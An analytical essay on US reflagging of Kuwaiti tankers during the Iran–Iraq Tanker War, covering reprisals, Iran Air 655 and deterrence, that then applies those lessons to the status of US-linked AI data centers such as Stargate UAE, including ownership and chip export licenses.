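On October 17, US officials discussed as many as a dozen ways to retaliate, including strikes on the Silkworm sites, military bases and particular Iranian ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He Shuttled Between Crisis Talks, Wife's Bedside*. British diplomats heard that Reagan chose from a list of six targets and took the most modest military option he was offered. The target was the Rashadat oil platform, which no longer produced oil. Iranian forces used it to watch shipping and to launch small boats and helicopters.

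General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, later explained that he wanted to "put out their eyes" and that the platforms were "unambiguously offshore." The launchers at Faw were also outside Iran, on an Iraqi peninsula. But Iran and Iraq were fighting over the peninsula, and an American strike there would have looked like joining the ground war on Iraq's side.

On October 19 American warships gave the Iranians on the platform 20 minutes to leave, a warning Reagan had added himself. The ships then fired about a thousand shells. One structure burned quickly, but another stood until Navy commandos destroyed it with explosives. Nobody died. In a letter to Congress, also held by the Reagan Library, Reagan said the attack was self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice later examined that claim.

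Sungari and Sea Isle City are a useful comparison for thinking about data centers. Sungari was American-owned and flew a foreign flag, while Sea Isle City was Kuwaiti-owned and flew the American flag. Iran hit both in the same waters within about a day, and the Congressional Research Service chronology describes the attack on Rashadat as retaliation for Sea Isle City alone. In his letter, Reagan mentioned attacks on neutral ships only as background. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had little time to respond to the Sungari attack before Sea Isle City was hit, and an American was among the wounded on Sea Isle City. Still, the administration treated the flag as the reason to act, even though the American company's loss was far larger than any financial stake the United States had in the Kuwaiti ship.

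Iran replied on October 22, three days after the attack on Rashadat. Another missile, apparently a Silkworm, struck Kuwait's Sea Island terminal, a platform about ten miles offshore where tankers loaded crude oil. It injured at least three people. Kelley writes that Sea Island handled a third of Kuwait's oil exports. It was also the only Kuwaiti terminal deep enough for the biggest tankers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran attack begs question of US Gulf role*. Iranian leaders had promised revenge for Rashadat, but Iran did not claim the Sea Island attack.

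The United States did not retaliate this time. Sea Island was Kuwaiti property in Kuwaiti waters, and the United States had promised to protect only ships. Lack of evidence was not the reason, since the missile, launch area and attacker were almost certainly the same as in the attack on Sea Isle City. When American forces struck Iranian platforms again in April 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ships Blast Iran Oil Platforms in Retaliation Act* counted it as only the second such attack, after Rashadat. Kuwait defended itself partly with barges that carried radar decoys, one of which drew off another Silkworm in December.

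The missile strike on Sea Island is a closer parallel to an attack on a data center than the mine strike on Bridgeton. Sea Island was a large installation that Kuwait could not move or easily replace, and it remained within range of Iranian missiles.

### Samuel B. Roberts and Operation Praying Mantis

The winter was calmer for the convoys. Escorts took 27 merchant ships through in November and December without interference from either side, although sailors on the frigate Carr killed an Indian fisherman when they fired on a boat that came too close to an American ship. In February an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the destroyer Chandler and missed.

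American officers disliked watching Iran attack ships under other flags. In March 1988 their new commander in the Gulf, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, told his captains to "explore the gray area between shooting and standing idly" by. They began to shadow Iranian warships and get in their way. Commander Paul Rinn of the frigate Samuel B. Roberts was the most eager. On March 1 he stopped an Iranian frigate from boarding a merchant ship registered in Basra, Iraq. Kelley thinks this exceeded Rinn's authority, because it interfered with Iran's wartime right of search.

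On April 14 lookouts on the Roberts spotted three mines ahead. Rinn was backing the ship away when it struck another mine. The explosion broke the keel, caused flooding and fire, and injured ten sailors. The crew kept the ship afloat. Repairs cost about $57 million.

Attribution was much easier than it had been for Bridgeton. Investigators found more mines nearby that had no barnacles or other marine growth, which meant they had been laid recently. In a letter held by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan wrote that the mines were the same type as those on Iran Ajr and carried markings from the same series. The capture of Iran Ajr had therefore made it possible to trace the mines to Iran, even though nobody had seen Iran lay them. Kelley adds that the Revolutionary Guards had laid this field against the wishes of the regular navy, which had tried to clear it.

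Reagan's advisers agreed to retaliate but disagreed about how much. Frank Carlucci, by then secretary of defense, wanted little more than an attack on a couple of platforms. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, pointed out that nobody had died. Less proposed destroying the naval headquarters at Bandar Abbas, on Iran's coast, and mining the port. Crowe argued that the United States should at least sink a ship. Crist recalled that nobody in Washington supported attacking the mainland unless Iran fired Silkworms at American ships. He presumably meant warships, since a Silkworm had already hit an American merchant ship without leading to such an attack.

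They settled on two oil platforms, Sassan and Sirri, and an Iranian warship. Crowe wanted to sink the frigate Sabalan, which had a reputation for firing on the crew quarters of merchant ships. Sirri was still operating and handled about 8 percent of Iran's oil exports, according to Selby. Choosing it as a target made the United States look less neutral, because Iraq had spent years attacking Iran's oil exports.

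Operation Praying Mantis began on the morning of April 18. American ships warned the men on both platforms to leave, shelled the platforms, and landed Marines on Sassan to plant explosives. The operation quickly grew beyond the plan when Iran fought back. The patrol ship Joshan fired a missile that narrowly missed the cruiser Wainwright, and three American ships sank Joshan. Iranian speedboats attacked an oil field in the southern Gulf and hit an American-flagged supply ship, the Willi Tide. The frigate Sahand fired at American aircraft, which hit it with missiles and bombs until its ammunition exploded. Most of its 135 crew died. A bomb also disabled Sabalan, but Crowe told Carlucci that "we've shed enough blood today" and called off the final attack.

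By Kelley's count, Iran had six vessels sunk, another frigate badly damaged and three oil platforms damaged. Selby estimates that Iran lost half its active navy. The United States lost one helicopter and its crew of two. Iran claimed to have shot it down, but the wreckage showed no sign of battle damage, and the pilots may have flown into the sea while trying to avoid Iranian fire.

Reagan had written in his diary that he wanted to destroy property rather than kill people, and Carlucci had hoped for no deaths on either side. That approach had worked at Rashadat, where the Iranians left without fighting. In April, Iran's captains chose to attack a much stronger force. Even if a government limits the targets of a reprisal, it needs the other side's restraint to keep the fighting limited.

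Washington respected one limit throughout. It suspected an Iranian auxiliary ship, the Charak, of laying the mine that hit the Roberts. On April 21 Reagan authorized American forces to board the ship and sink it if it carried mines. The next day he learned that it had returned to port, and American forces left it alone.

Iran again responded by firing at Kuwait. It launched a Scud ballistic missile at the Getty oil fields, which an American company operated near Kuwait's southwestern border, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iranian missile makes a point*. The refinery and industrial complex at al-Ahmadi would have been an easier target. A Western diplomat in the Gulf interpreted the launch as retaliation for the platforms, much like the October attack on Sea Island. Kelley records no American strike in response. The American operator's presence may have attracted the missile.

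### Iran Air 655

Carlucci announced the wider protection for neutral ships on April 29. It covered friendly ships under attack outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared, as long as the ships carried no contraband and did not resist a lawful search. Iran alone was attacking ships outside those zones, so in practice the policy applied only to Iranian attacks. Those attacks had already declined since Praying Mantis.

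The cruiser Vincennes, which had one of the Navy's most advanced air-defense radars, arrived in late May, partly to fill a gap in radar cover around the Strait of Hormuz. On July 2 the frigate Elmer Montgomery drove off Iranian boats that had attacked a Danish ship, the first use of the wider policy. The next morning the frigate saw Iranian boats gathering near merchant ships, and Vincennes came to help.

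Iranian gunners fired near the cruiser's helicopter, which had probably flown closer to the boats than the four miles the rules allowed. Captain Will Rogers asked Less for permission to attack the boats. Less checked that the boats were not leaving, then agreed, and the American ships opened fire at 9:43. The chase took them into Iranian waters. At 9:47 an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and flew toward the fight. The crew of Vincennes mistook it for an F-14 fighter and launched two missiles, as an editor's note to *Reagan on Iran Air 655* (2014) recounts. All 290 people on board died.

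The rules told captains to identify an unknown aircraft before attacking, unless it showed hostile intent. They also stressed a captain's duty to defend his ship, in a line Kelley quotes: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." This was the lesson of the Stark, whose crew had failed to defend it properly against an approaching Iraqi jet. But it also made captains more likely to fire on an aircraft they had wrongly identified.

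Kelley argues that the disaster would not have happened under the original policy. Selby writes that Vincennes was answering a call for help from two neutral tankers, but Kelley, relying on the Navy's investigation, says no merchant ship asked for help that morning. Either way, the American ships were confronting Iranian boats that had threatened foreign vessels, which the Navy had no orders to protect three months earlier.

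### The cost

The Navy had completed 90 convoys by the end of September 1988, when it stopped escorting each one individually. Those convoys included 198 ship voyages, many of them repeat trips by the same tankers. Kelley counts 127 convoys and 259 voyages, but his totals run to December and include the looser arrangement that followed. Bridgeton is the only merchant ship he describes as damaged under escort.

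Iraq killed far more Americans than Iran did. Its attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors before the convoys began, even though the escorts would indirectly help Iraq. Only two Americans died in the clashes with Iran, both helicopter crewmen, in April 1988. Five Iranians died on Iran Ajr and at least two in the fight on October 8. There is no firm figure for Iranian deaths in Praying Mantis. More people probably died on the Airbus than in all of these incidents combined. Across the whole Tanker War, more than a hundred merchant seamen died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor*.

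The operation's financial cost was fairly low. GAO's figures cover only extra costs from July 1987 to January 1990. They leave out ordinary military pay and most of what the Navy would have spent anyway on running its ships. They also do not list repairs to the Stark.

| Extra cost to the United States | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operations | 315 |
| Repairs to Samuel B. Roberts | 57 |
| Army equipment | 22 |
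| Fuel from host countries | −155 |
| **Net cost** | **about 240** |

Repairing the Roberts after it hit one cheap mine cost almost a quarter of the net total. GAO also estimated each navy's share of the ships in the Gulf from October 1987 to August 1988, weighting them by American operating costs. The United States provided about 40 percent and France 34 percent. France's share was that large mainly because it sent an aircraft carrier. The European navies were protecting their own merchant ships. The Gulf states provided ports, bases and the fuel, which covered about two-fifths of the American costs.

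## Whether the American flag deterred Iran

Iran attacked about twice as many ships in the second half of 1987, when the convoys began, as in the first half. But it hit only two of the eleven reflagged tankers during the whole operation. So the answer to whether the flag deterred Iran is different for the reflagged tankers, other ships, Kuwait's oil exports and Iran's willingness to continue the war.

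### The eleven tankers

Bridgeton struck a mine while under escort, and a missile hit Sea Isle City after its escorts had left. That is two hits in about 200 escorted voyages. The U.S. Naval Institute article estimates that 1 to 2 percent of ships in the Gulf came under attack, so 200 ordinary voyages might have produced two to four hits. This comparison makes the escorted tankers look only slightly safer than other ships, if at all, but it understates the escorts' effect because Iran had been concentrating on Kuwaiti trade, and a tanker bound for Kuwait ran a much higher risk than the average ship.

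The tankers were hit too few times before and after the reflagging to show a change. By June 1987 Iran had hit three of the Kuwaiti ships awaiting escort, according to a New York Times headline that Kelley lists. There were two hits after the reflagging.

The way Iran attacked is better evidence, and it suggests that Iran avoided an open fight over the reflagged tankers. The Revolutionary Guards, whose navy consisted mainly of small boats, carried out 58 of Iran's 76 attacks on shipping between April and December 1987. Yet Kelley records no open attack by boat, frigate or aircraft on any of the eleven tankers. One of the two hits came from a mine, which Iran could deny laying, and the other from a missile battery far out of sight. In August 1987 an Iranian warship approached a convoy but turned away when an American frigate moved in between.

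Iran may have been avoiding the warships rather than the flag, since the tankers got both at once. The closest test of the flag alone is the Sea Isle City, which had no escort when the missile hit it. The flag did not prevent that attack, although the crew that fired the missile may not have known which tanker it would hit.

### Other ships in the Gulf

The most useful monthly figures come from a history of the Tanker War by Martin Navias and E. R. Hooton, whose counts Kelley reprints. Grouped by half-year, they look like this:

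| Period | Attacks by Iraq | Attacks by Iran | Iranian attacks per Iraqi attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1987 | 27 | 29 | 1.1 |
| July–December 1987 | 70 | 60 | 0.9 |
| January–June 1988 | 36 | 41 | 1.1 |
| July–August 1988 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that supplied the 1987 figures for the American newspapers' count, recorded 32 Iranian attacks in the first half of that year and 59 in the second, so the doubling appears in more than one dataset.

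Iran attacked more often after the convoys began, but Iraq's attacks rose even faster, and Iran usually attacked in response to Iraq. Relative to the number of Iraqi attacks, Iran was about as active as before, so the increase does not show that the convoys provoked it.

The timing also makes the convoys' effect hard to judge. On July 20, 1987, two days before the first convoy sailed, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 598, which demanded a ceasefire. Both sides then stopped openly attacking ships until Iraq resumed on August 29 and Iran followed two days later. Neither the quiet in August nor the violence in September can therefore be attributed to the Navy. European warships were also arriving during these months. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these influences or show how many ships Iran would have attacked if the United States had stayed out.

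The August pause suggests that Iran would have stopped attacking ships if Iraq had stopped too. Britain and the United States had pressed Iraq to leave ships alone because they expected Iran to do the same, and Mobley shows that they were largely right, although Iran's mines remained a danger throughout. In September Iran hinted to Washington that it would stop again if someone restrained Iraq. Nobody did, probably because Iraq had seen no diplomatic progress in return for the first pause.

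### Where Iran turned instead

Iran shifted its attacks away from Kuwait's trade. From September 1986, 28 of its next 31 attacks were on ships bound for Kuwait, according to an American military message cited by the historian David Crist in *Gulf of Conflict* (2009). He also mentions a count of 30 out of 44 by July 1987. After the escorts began, the U.S. Naval Institute article reports only 16 attacks on ships using Kuwaiti ports in the rest of 1987, when Iran made about 60 attacks. The counts come from different sources, so the proportions are rough, but Kuwait's share seems to have fallen from at least two-thirds to about a quarter.

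Kelley argues that Iran, having decided against attacking American-flagged ships, compensated by attacking other neutral ships that traded with Kuwait and its neighbors. In early 1988 it most often attacked Greek, Danish, Norwegian and Spanish ships, and most of the attacks took place off the United Arab Emirates and around the Strait of Hormuz. These attacks also hurt Iran. Italy, for example, sent warships to the Gulf after the Revolutionary Guards attacked an Italian cargo ship.

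The flag alone can hardly explain such a large shift. The eleven tankers were a small part of Kuwait's traffic, and many ships without American flags still sailed there. The American patrols in the northern Gulf are a more likely cause because they made it harder for Iranian boats to operate on the route to Kuwait. Iraq had also extended its attacks south to the strait, and Iran may have followed.

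Iran also changed weapons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, it switched whenever one tactic failed or met an effective defense. In 1987 it supplemented its speedboat attacks with mines, Silkworm missiles and frigate guns. Iran laid the first mines near Kuwait in May, two months before Bridgeton sailed, so the convoys did not prompt them. But Crist counts 91 mines in six operations aimed at the American effort between then and April 1988. The United Nations list attributes 8 of the 169 attacks in 1987 to mines, although it gives no weapon for many of the others.

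Iran's missile attacks on Kuwait's oil terminals, which the flag did not cover, were another way around the escorts.

Iran never fired a Silkworm missile from the Strait of Hormuz, although in 1987 it built nine sites for them around the strait, which every convoy had to pass. That June the United States warned Iran through the Swiss embassy, and Crist writes that Washington regarded the use of these missiles against the convoys as tantamount to a declaration of war. William Odom, who then directed the National Security Agency, told Crist that only Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, could authorize a launch.

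This is the best evidence of deterrence in the operation. Iran had its own reason for restraint, because it exported its oil through the same strait. Still, the American threat concerned a specific weapon, and the man who controlled it could weigh the consequences.

Iran's government had looser control over the rest of its forces. In July 1987 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, assured Japan's foreign minister that Iran would not attack Japanese ships. Iranian forces then attacked two Japanese tankers, and Crist blames officers who ignored their orders. A threat to punish Iran could not reliably deter such officers.

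### Kuwait's oil exports

Iran had never stopped Kuwait's exports, as Weinberger had admitted, so the reflagging did not rescue them. The escorts also did little for Kuwait's main export, crude oil, most of which still left on ships without American protection. In December 1987 Iran attacked three neutral crude carriers in quick succession, and Kuwait reportedly risked missing deliveries to Europe and East Asia. Insurance rates for Gulf shipping rose again that year.

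By the end of 1987, the Tanker War as a whole had still not seriously reduced Gulf oil exports or raised world prices, for reasons that did not depend on the American flag. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, these were the Arab states' pipelines, ample oil from other regions and the small proportion of ships that came under attack.

### Protection without the flag

For the first nine months, the Navy largely limited its protection to ships flying the American flag. In October 1987 the administration reportedly turned down an informal request from its commander in the Gulf to help some foreign ships under attack. Navy helicopters could rescue the crews afterward, as they did in December when they took 11 people off a burning Cypriot tanker, but they could not drive off the attackers.

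Other navies were less strict. By the end of 1987, some British and French captains were quietly letting foreign merchant ships join the back of their convoys. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, this gave some of those ships real protection even though they had not changed flags.

American officials had discussed protecting all neutral ships since the summer of 1987, but Weinberger and General Crist opposed it. After the battle of April 18, 1988, Admiral Crowe took the idea to Carlucci, who had replaced Weinberger, as a way to increase pressure on Iran. Kelley writes that the administration hoped Iran was close to accepting a ceasefire. The policy Carlucci announced on April 29 did not require neutral ships to change their flags, ownership or crews.

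In a passage of his memoirs quoted by Selby, Weinberger says that protecting the tankers would have required the same forces whether or not Kuwait reflagged them, and that the choice seemed "immaterial" to him. According to Selby, Weinberger and Carlucci had been willing to protect all of Kuwait's tankers under any flag, but Kuwait preferred to put all eleven under the American flag.

Iran's attacks on ships fell from 13 in March 1988 to 7 in April, 5 in May and 3 in June, by Navias and Hooton's count. Iraq made 13 attacks in May, and Iran would normally have answered most of them. If Iran had respected only the flag, it should have kept attacking foreign ships at the old rate.

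The new policy of helping foreign ships was probably not the main reason Iran's attacks declined. They had already declined after Iran lost much of its fleet on April 18, and the Navy did not help a foreign ship under the policy until July 2. But the figures are consistent with Iran responding more to American force than to the nationality of its targets. Until April 1988, the flag mattered mainly because it determined which ships American forces would protect.

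### What officials expected

Armacost told senators that it would be "foolhardy" for Iran to attack American-flagged ships, because they would have American captains, carry no contraband, pose no danger to Iran, and be defended by the Navy. Richer (2024), in *No Sense in Military Terms*, thinks Armacost misunderstood how Iran saw the tankers. Iran regarded Kuwait's trade as part of Iraq's war effort, whatever each ship carried.

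The intelligence agencies were more pessimistic. In their June 1987 estimate, they considered both an eventual attack on an escorted tanker and a direct attack on an American warship possible. The senior intelligence officer for the region added that month that the threat of a major strike on Iran's coast might not make Iran back down. CIA director William Webster later said that policymakers "had gotten ahead of" the analysts by deciding to reflag the tankers before knowing all the implications.

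Crist gives a different impression, writing that the intelligence agencies shared the commanders' confidence. The document he cites is an earlier forecast by the regional command's own intelligence staff. It ranked Iran's likely responses in this order:

1. More attacks on unescorted ships
2. Mines, used for harassment
3. Terrorism
4. Attacks on escorted ships
5. Attacks on American warships

This was quite a good list of what Iran might do. Iran attacked more unescorted ships and laid mines that damaged an escorted tanker and later an American frigate. The warning about terrorism was less accurate, at least for American forces, since Crist finds no evidence that Iran attempted a suicide or commando attack on them.

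Weinberger's forecast was narrower than Armacost's because it covered only open attacks on American-flagged merchant ships. It held for most of the operation, but commanders acted as if Iran would not challenge the convoys at all. Even after four ships hit mines near Kuwait in the spring of 1987, the regional command assumed that Iran was only trying to intimidate Kuwait and would have to accept the convoys once they started. After Bridgeton hit a mine, Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, concluded that the threat of the aircraft carrier had not been enough and told Crist that "deterrence failed."

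Kelley blames the planners for paying too little attention to Iranian politics. They had not considered that a clash with the Navy had advantages for some in Tehran. Iran's leaders presented the war as a defense of Islam, and a confrontation with the United States helped the radicals among them revive declining public support. Many Iranians already distrusted the United States for its part in the 1953 coup against Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq and for its silence about Iraqi attacks on Iranian ships.

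### Why Iran stopped fighting

Mobley concludes that American reprisals through April 1988 did not break Iran's determination to attack merchant ships. The monthly figures for the autumn support him. After the Navy destroyed the Rashadat platform in October 1987, Iran made 10 attacks in November and 17 in December, its highest monthly total of the year.

Crist describes narrower effects. Iran laid no mines for about six months after losing the minelayer Iran Ajr in September 1987, and none between the battle of April 1988 and the ceasefire that summer. It also kept most of its surviving warships in port. His account relies heavily on American officers and intelligence, but it is compatible with Mobley's. American force made Iran more careful about fighting the United States well before any sign that Iran was sparing other countries' ships.

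Neither effect explains the ceasefire. Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula on April 17 and 18, while the U.S. Navy was fighting Iran at sea. By late June Iraq had driven Iranian forces out of southern Iraq, and on July 13 its troops entered Iran for the first time since 1982. Iran accepted Resolution 598 a few days later.

The resolution required both armies to withdraw to the border. In July 1987 only Iran held enemy territory, so complying would have meant giving up its main bargaining chip. Richer argues that losing Faw mattered more than losing ships, because Iran lost that leverage. Life in Iran had also become much harder. Iraq hit Iranian cities with 160 missiles in early 1988, and 1.5 million people fled Tehran.

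The American action that did most to end the war may have been the accidental shooting down of Iran Air 655, which had nothing to do with the flag on Kuwait's tankers. Crist writes that Khomeini believed the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately, to force Iran to stop fighting. Kelley thinks the disaster gave Iran's leaders political cover for a decision they already needed to make. Selby suspects that it influenced them more than anything else the United States did, and describes the rest of the American contribution as "mostly at the margins."

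### Success, luck or miscalculation

Kelley notes that most writers call the operation a success, and he agrees that the United States had largely achieved its aims by April 1988. It had limited Soviet influence, reassured the Gulf monarchies and brought nearly all the reflagged tankers through safely. The first two aims depended more on the Navy's presence than on Iran's behavior, so the United States could have achieved both without deterring Iran.

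In July 1987 Navy Secretary James Webb complained to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that the mission had no clear objectives and that nobody would know when "we had won." Weinberger replied that the United States would win each time a merchant ship made the trip without an Iranian attack. Nearly every convoy met this easy standard, but most ships that sailed outside the convoys also avoided attack.

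Kelley's main criticism is that the United States was lucky. He points out that the mine that damaged the Bridgeton, only two months after the attack on the Stark, could have sunk a warship. Senator John Warner had warned Crowe that the loss of a single man would force the Navy out of the Gulf. Kelley also thinks Washington might well have bombed the Iranian mainland if the Samuel B. Roberts had sunk in 1988.

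The second danger seems more realistic than the first. Congress did not stop the reflagging after the attack on the Stark, and when two American airmen died in April 1988, the administration expanded the mission. But the Roberts nearly sank, and Reagan's advisers argued for restraint partly because nobody aboard had died. The operation stayed limited in part because the ship's crew kept it afloat.

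Richer thinks the two governments misjudged each other. He argues that Iran was losing options and used methods that had brought little response before. Iran had mined ships near Kuwait, and then the Bridgeton, without any American reprisal, so he thinks it could not have expected the battle that followed the mining of the Roberts.

Richer's account of the Iranian side goes too far. Secretary of State Shultz told the British that the United States had warned Iran about mines four times in the autumn of 1987. According to Crist, Iranian leaders debated in early 1988 whether to resume mining, and some objected that it would draw the Americans in further. They apparently understood the risk, even if they underestimated the size of the response. Richer is more convincing about the American side, where officials kept expressing surprise. After the Roberts hit a mine, Carlucci said that Iran's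 behavior "certainly makes no sense in military terms."

The political scientist Janice Gross Stein criticized the US strategy in a 1988–89 article in *International Security*, "The Wrong Strategy in the Right Place." Kelley adopts her criticism that extending protection to neutral ships "lowered the threshold of crisis." An Iranian attack on almost any neutral merchant ship could now lead to a fight with the US Navy.

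American and Iranian forces fought only one more battle before the ceasefire, and Iran's attacks on shipping declined, so the policy did not lead to more frequent clashes. But that battle grew out of the protection of foreign ships and ended with the destruction of the airliner. Kelley adds that the policy helped Iraq, which could keep attacking Iran's tankers while the Navy discouraged Iran from retaliating. In May 1988, the first full month of the new policy, Iraq attacked more ships than in any other month that year.

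## What could take the place of a flag for a data center

Countries register ships, aircraft and satellites because these can leave every country's territory, and someone still has to be responsible for them. A data center stays in its host state, the country where it stands, so no register can give it American nationality.

An American claim on a data center therefore has to rest on something else, such as who owns the building, who runs it, who supplied the chips or what the two governments have agreed. Some of these ties give Washington a lot of control, but the 1987 arrangement also gave Kuwait's tankers the protection of the U.S. Navy.

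### American ownership

Amazon's sites are the simplest case. Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, groups its data centers into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. It runs the servers itself and rents computing power to customers. Cloud companies often lease their buildings, so an "Amazon-owned" data center may be Amazon's equipment in a building someone else owns.

Washington exercises its control through the company. Amazon has to obey American sanctions and export controls, and under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, it may have to give American investigators data it stores in any country. The host state has more direct power over the site. Brookings points out that local law may allow a government to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. In a crisis, American officials could pressure Amazon's managers in Seattle, but they could not take over a building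 in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent.

Companies, unlike buildings, have a nationality. The International Court of Justice ruled on this in the 1970 Barcelona Traction case, in which Judge Jessup also wrote his opinion on ships' flags. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The court rejected the claim because the company was Canadian, whoever held its shares. By that rule, if an American firm holds its Gulf data center through an Emirati subsidiary, the company that suffers any damage to it is Emirati.

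Even when the company is plainly American, its nationality only entitles the United States to press a claim on its behalf. Washington can decline to do so, and a claim for compensation offers far less protection than a naval escort.

In 1987, during the Tanker War, the Navy did not protect the Liberian-flagged tanker Sungari, even though it was American-owned. American companies abroad are in much the same position today, since the United States has no standing mission to guard their buildings.

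### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled in May 2025. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building AI data centers in the United States.

The land and the power supply are very probably Emirati-owned, because state companies dominate Abu Dhabi's electricity sector and an American purchase of the land would be surprising. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a ten-square-mile campus that will use nuclear, solar and gas power, but does not name an owner for the land or the power plants.

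Ownership of the buildings is clearer. G42 is paying for them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Although G42 is a company, an attack on its property would be hard to distinguish from an attack on the Emirati state.

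The chips may well be Emirati too. In the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, the entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the chips' "likely" owner. If that estimate is right, both the chips and the building destroyed by an Iranian missile would be Emirati property.

American companies are involved as operators and suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the data center, Nvidia is supplying its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco is providing security and networking equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*.

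Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user of the chips. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the campus's compute for American "hyperscalers," the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, and other cloud providers that the two governments approve. Many Emiratis will also depend on the output. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. An attack would interrupt public services in the UAE as well as an American company's business.

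Very little of this was running in early December 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that G42 had finished two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. The site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, at a capital cost of about $38 billion.

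The Straits Times' report cites people familiar with the plans who expect the campus's first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the later phases to be spread around the country. If so, "Stargate UAE" and its successors will resemble a fleet more than a single giant ship.

The division of labor partly resembles that on the Bridgeton, which had a Kuwaiti owner, a mostly foreign crew and an American master. But the master worked under American law because the ship was American, while OpenAI's and Oracle's staff in Abu Dhabi will work under Emirati law, in a building whose owner can presumably replace them when the contract allows. They could shut down their own software if Washington told them to, which would give the United States real leverage but no authority over the building.

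The precedent for relying on American operation of a site is no more encouraging than the Sungari case. Iran fired a Scud missile at the American-run Getty oil fields in April 1988, and there is no record of an American strike in response.

### Export licenses

Washington's strongest leverage over Stargate UAE comes from its export controls on chips. American law requires government approval to export the most advanced chips, and the controls still apply after delivery, so a buyer may also need approval to send them to another country or to another company in the same country. This gives Washington a veto over where the chips go next, similar to the one it had in 1987, when Chesapeake Shipping needed American permission to move a tanker to another country's register.

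The conditions can be quite detailed. In 2024 the United States approved chips for a data center in the UAE that Microsoft was to operate. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the license required Microsoft to keep out anyone from a country under an American arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. Microsoft later received another license, and its president, Brad Smith, emphasized the cybersecurity and physical security requirements in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025).

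The Gulf's own companies got approval later, in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. At that rate, the two finished buildings at Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 chips, twice what G42 could buy under the approval.

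The wider agreement with the UAE reportedly allows 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and the Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The other 400,000 were meant for data centers and projects under American management, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence export thousands AI chips UAE*. The agreement therefore favors American operators, regardless of who owns the building.

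Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, shows that a chip license can fall far short of an American claim to the site. On the day it got approval for 35,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, it said it planned to buy 600,000, according to KFGO, an American radio station's news site. It also announced plans with Elon Musk's company xAI for a 500-megawatt data center. Unless xAI or another American firm takes a stake in a site or runs it, Humain's data centers will be Saudi buildings holding Saudi-owned chips that are subject to American conditions.

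The Commerce Department described the conditions on G42 and Humain only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) urged the department to publish them, mainly so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to expect. Secrecy also makes the conditions nearly useless as a deterrent, because Iran cannot infer American intentions from rules it has never seen, whereas it could see the Bridgeton's name and flag.

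In July 2026 the department relaxed the rules for the UAE. Several American companies and their subsidiaries can now receive advanced chips there without a license, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Access to AI chips is still limited to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

One provision closely resembles reflagging. Some entities that the rule covers will lose their eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027." Kuwait set up a Delaware company to get the Navy's protection for its tankers, while these entities would become American to get easier access to chips.

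The same rule also made it easier for Americans to support the UAE's military drone programs. That may help the country defend itself, but it benefits the Emirati armed forces and has no particular connection to data centers. The security duties in a chip license fall on the license holder, who must keep unauthorized people away from the hardware. The published terms do not commit the United States to defend the hardware against missiles.

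Export controls also do not give Washington ownership of the chips. It can refuse the next shipment or revoke a license, and a data center that cannot replace its chips will fall behind within a few years. But revoking a license does not recover chips that are already installed, whereas in 1987 the government could have requisitioned the tankers themselves.

### Microsoft's stake in G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. According to *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks essay by the army veteran Kody McKinley, the investment came with audits, changes to G42's governance, the use of Microsoft's Azure cloud as G42's platform, and an end to G42's ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

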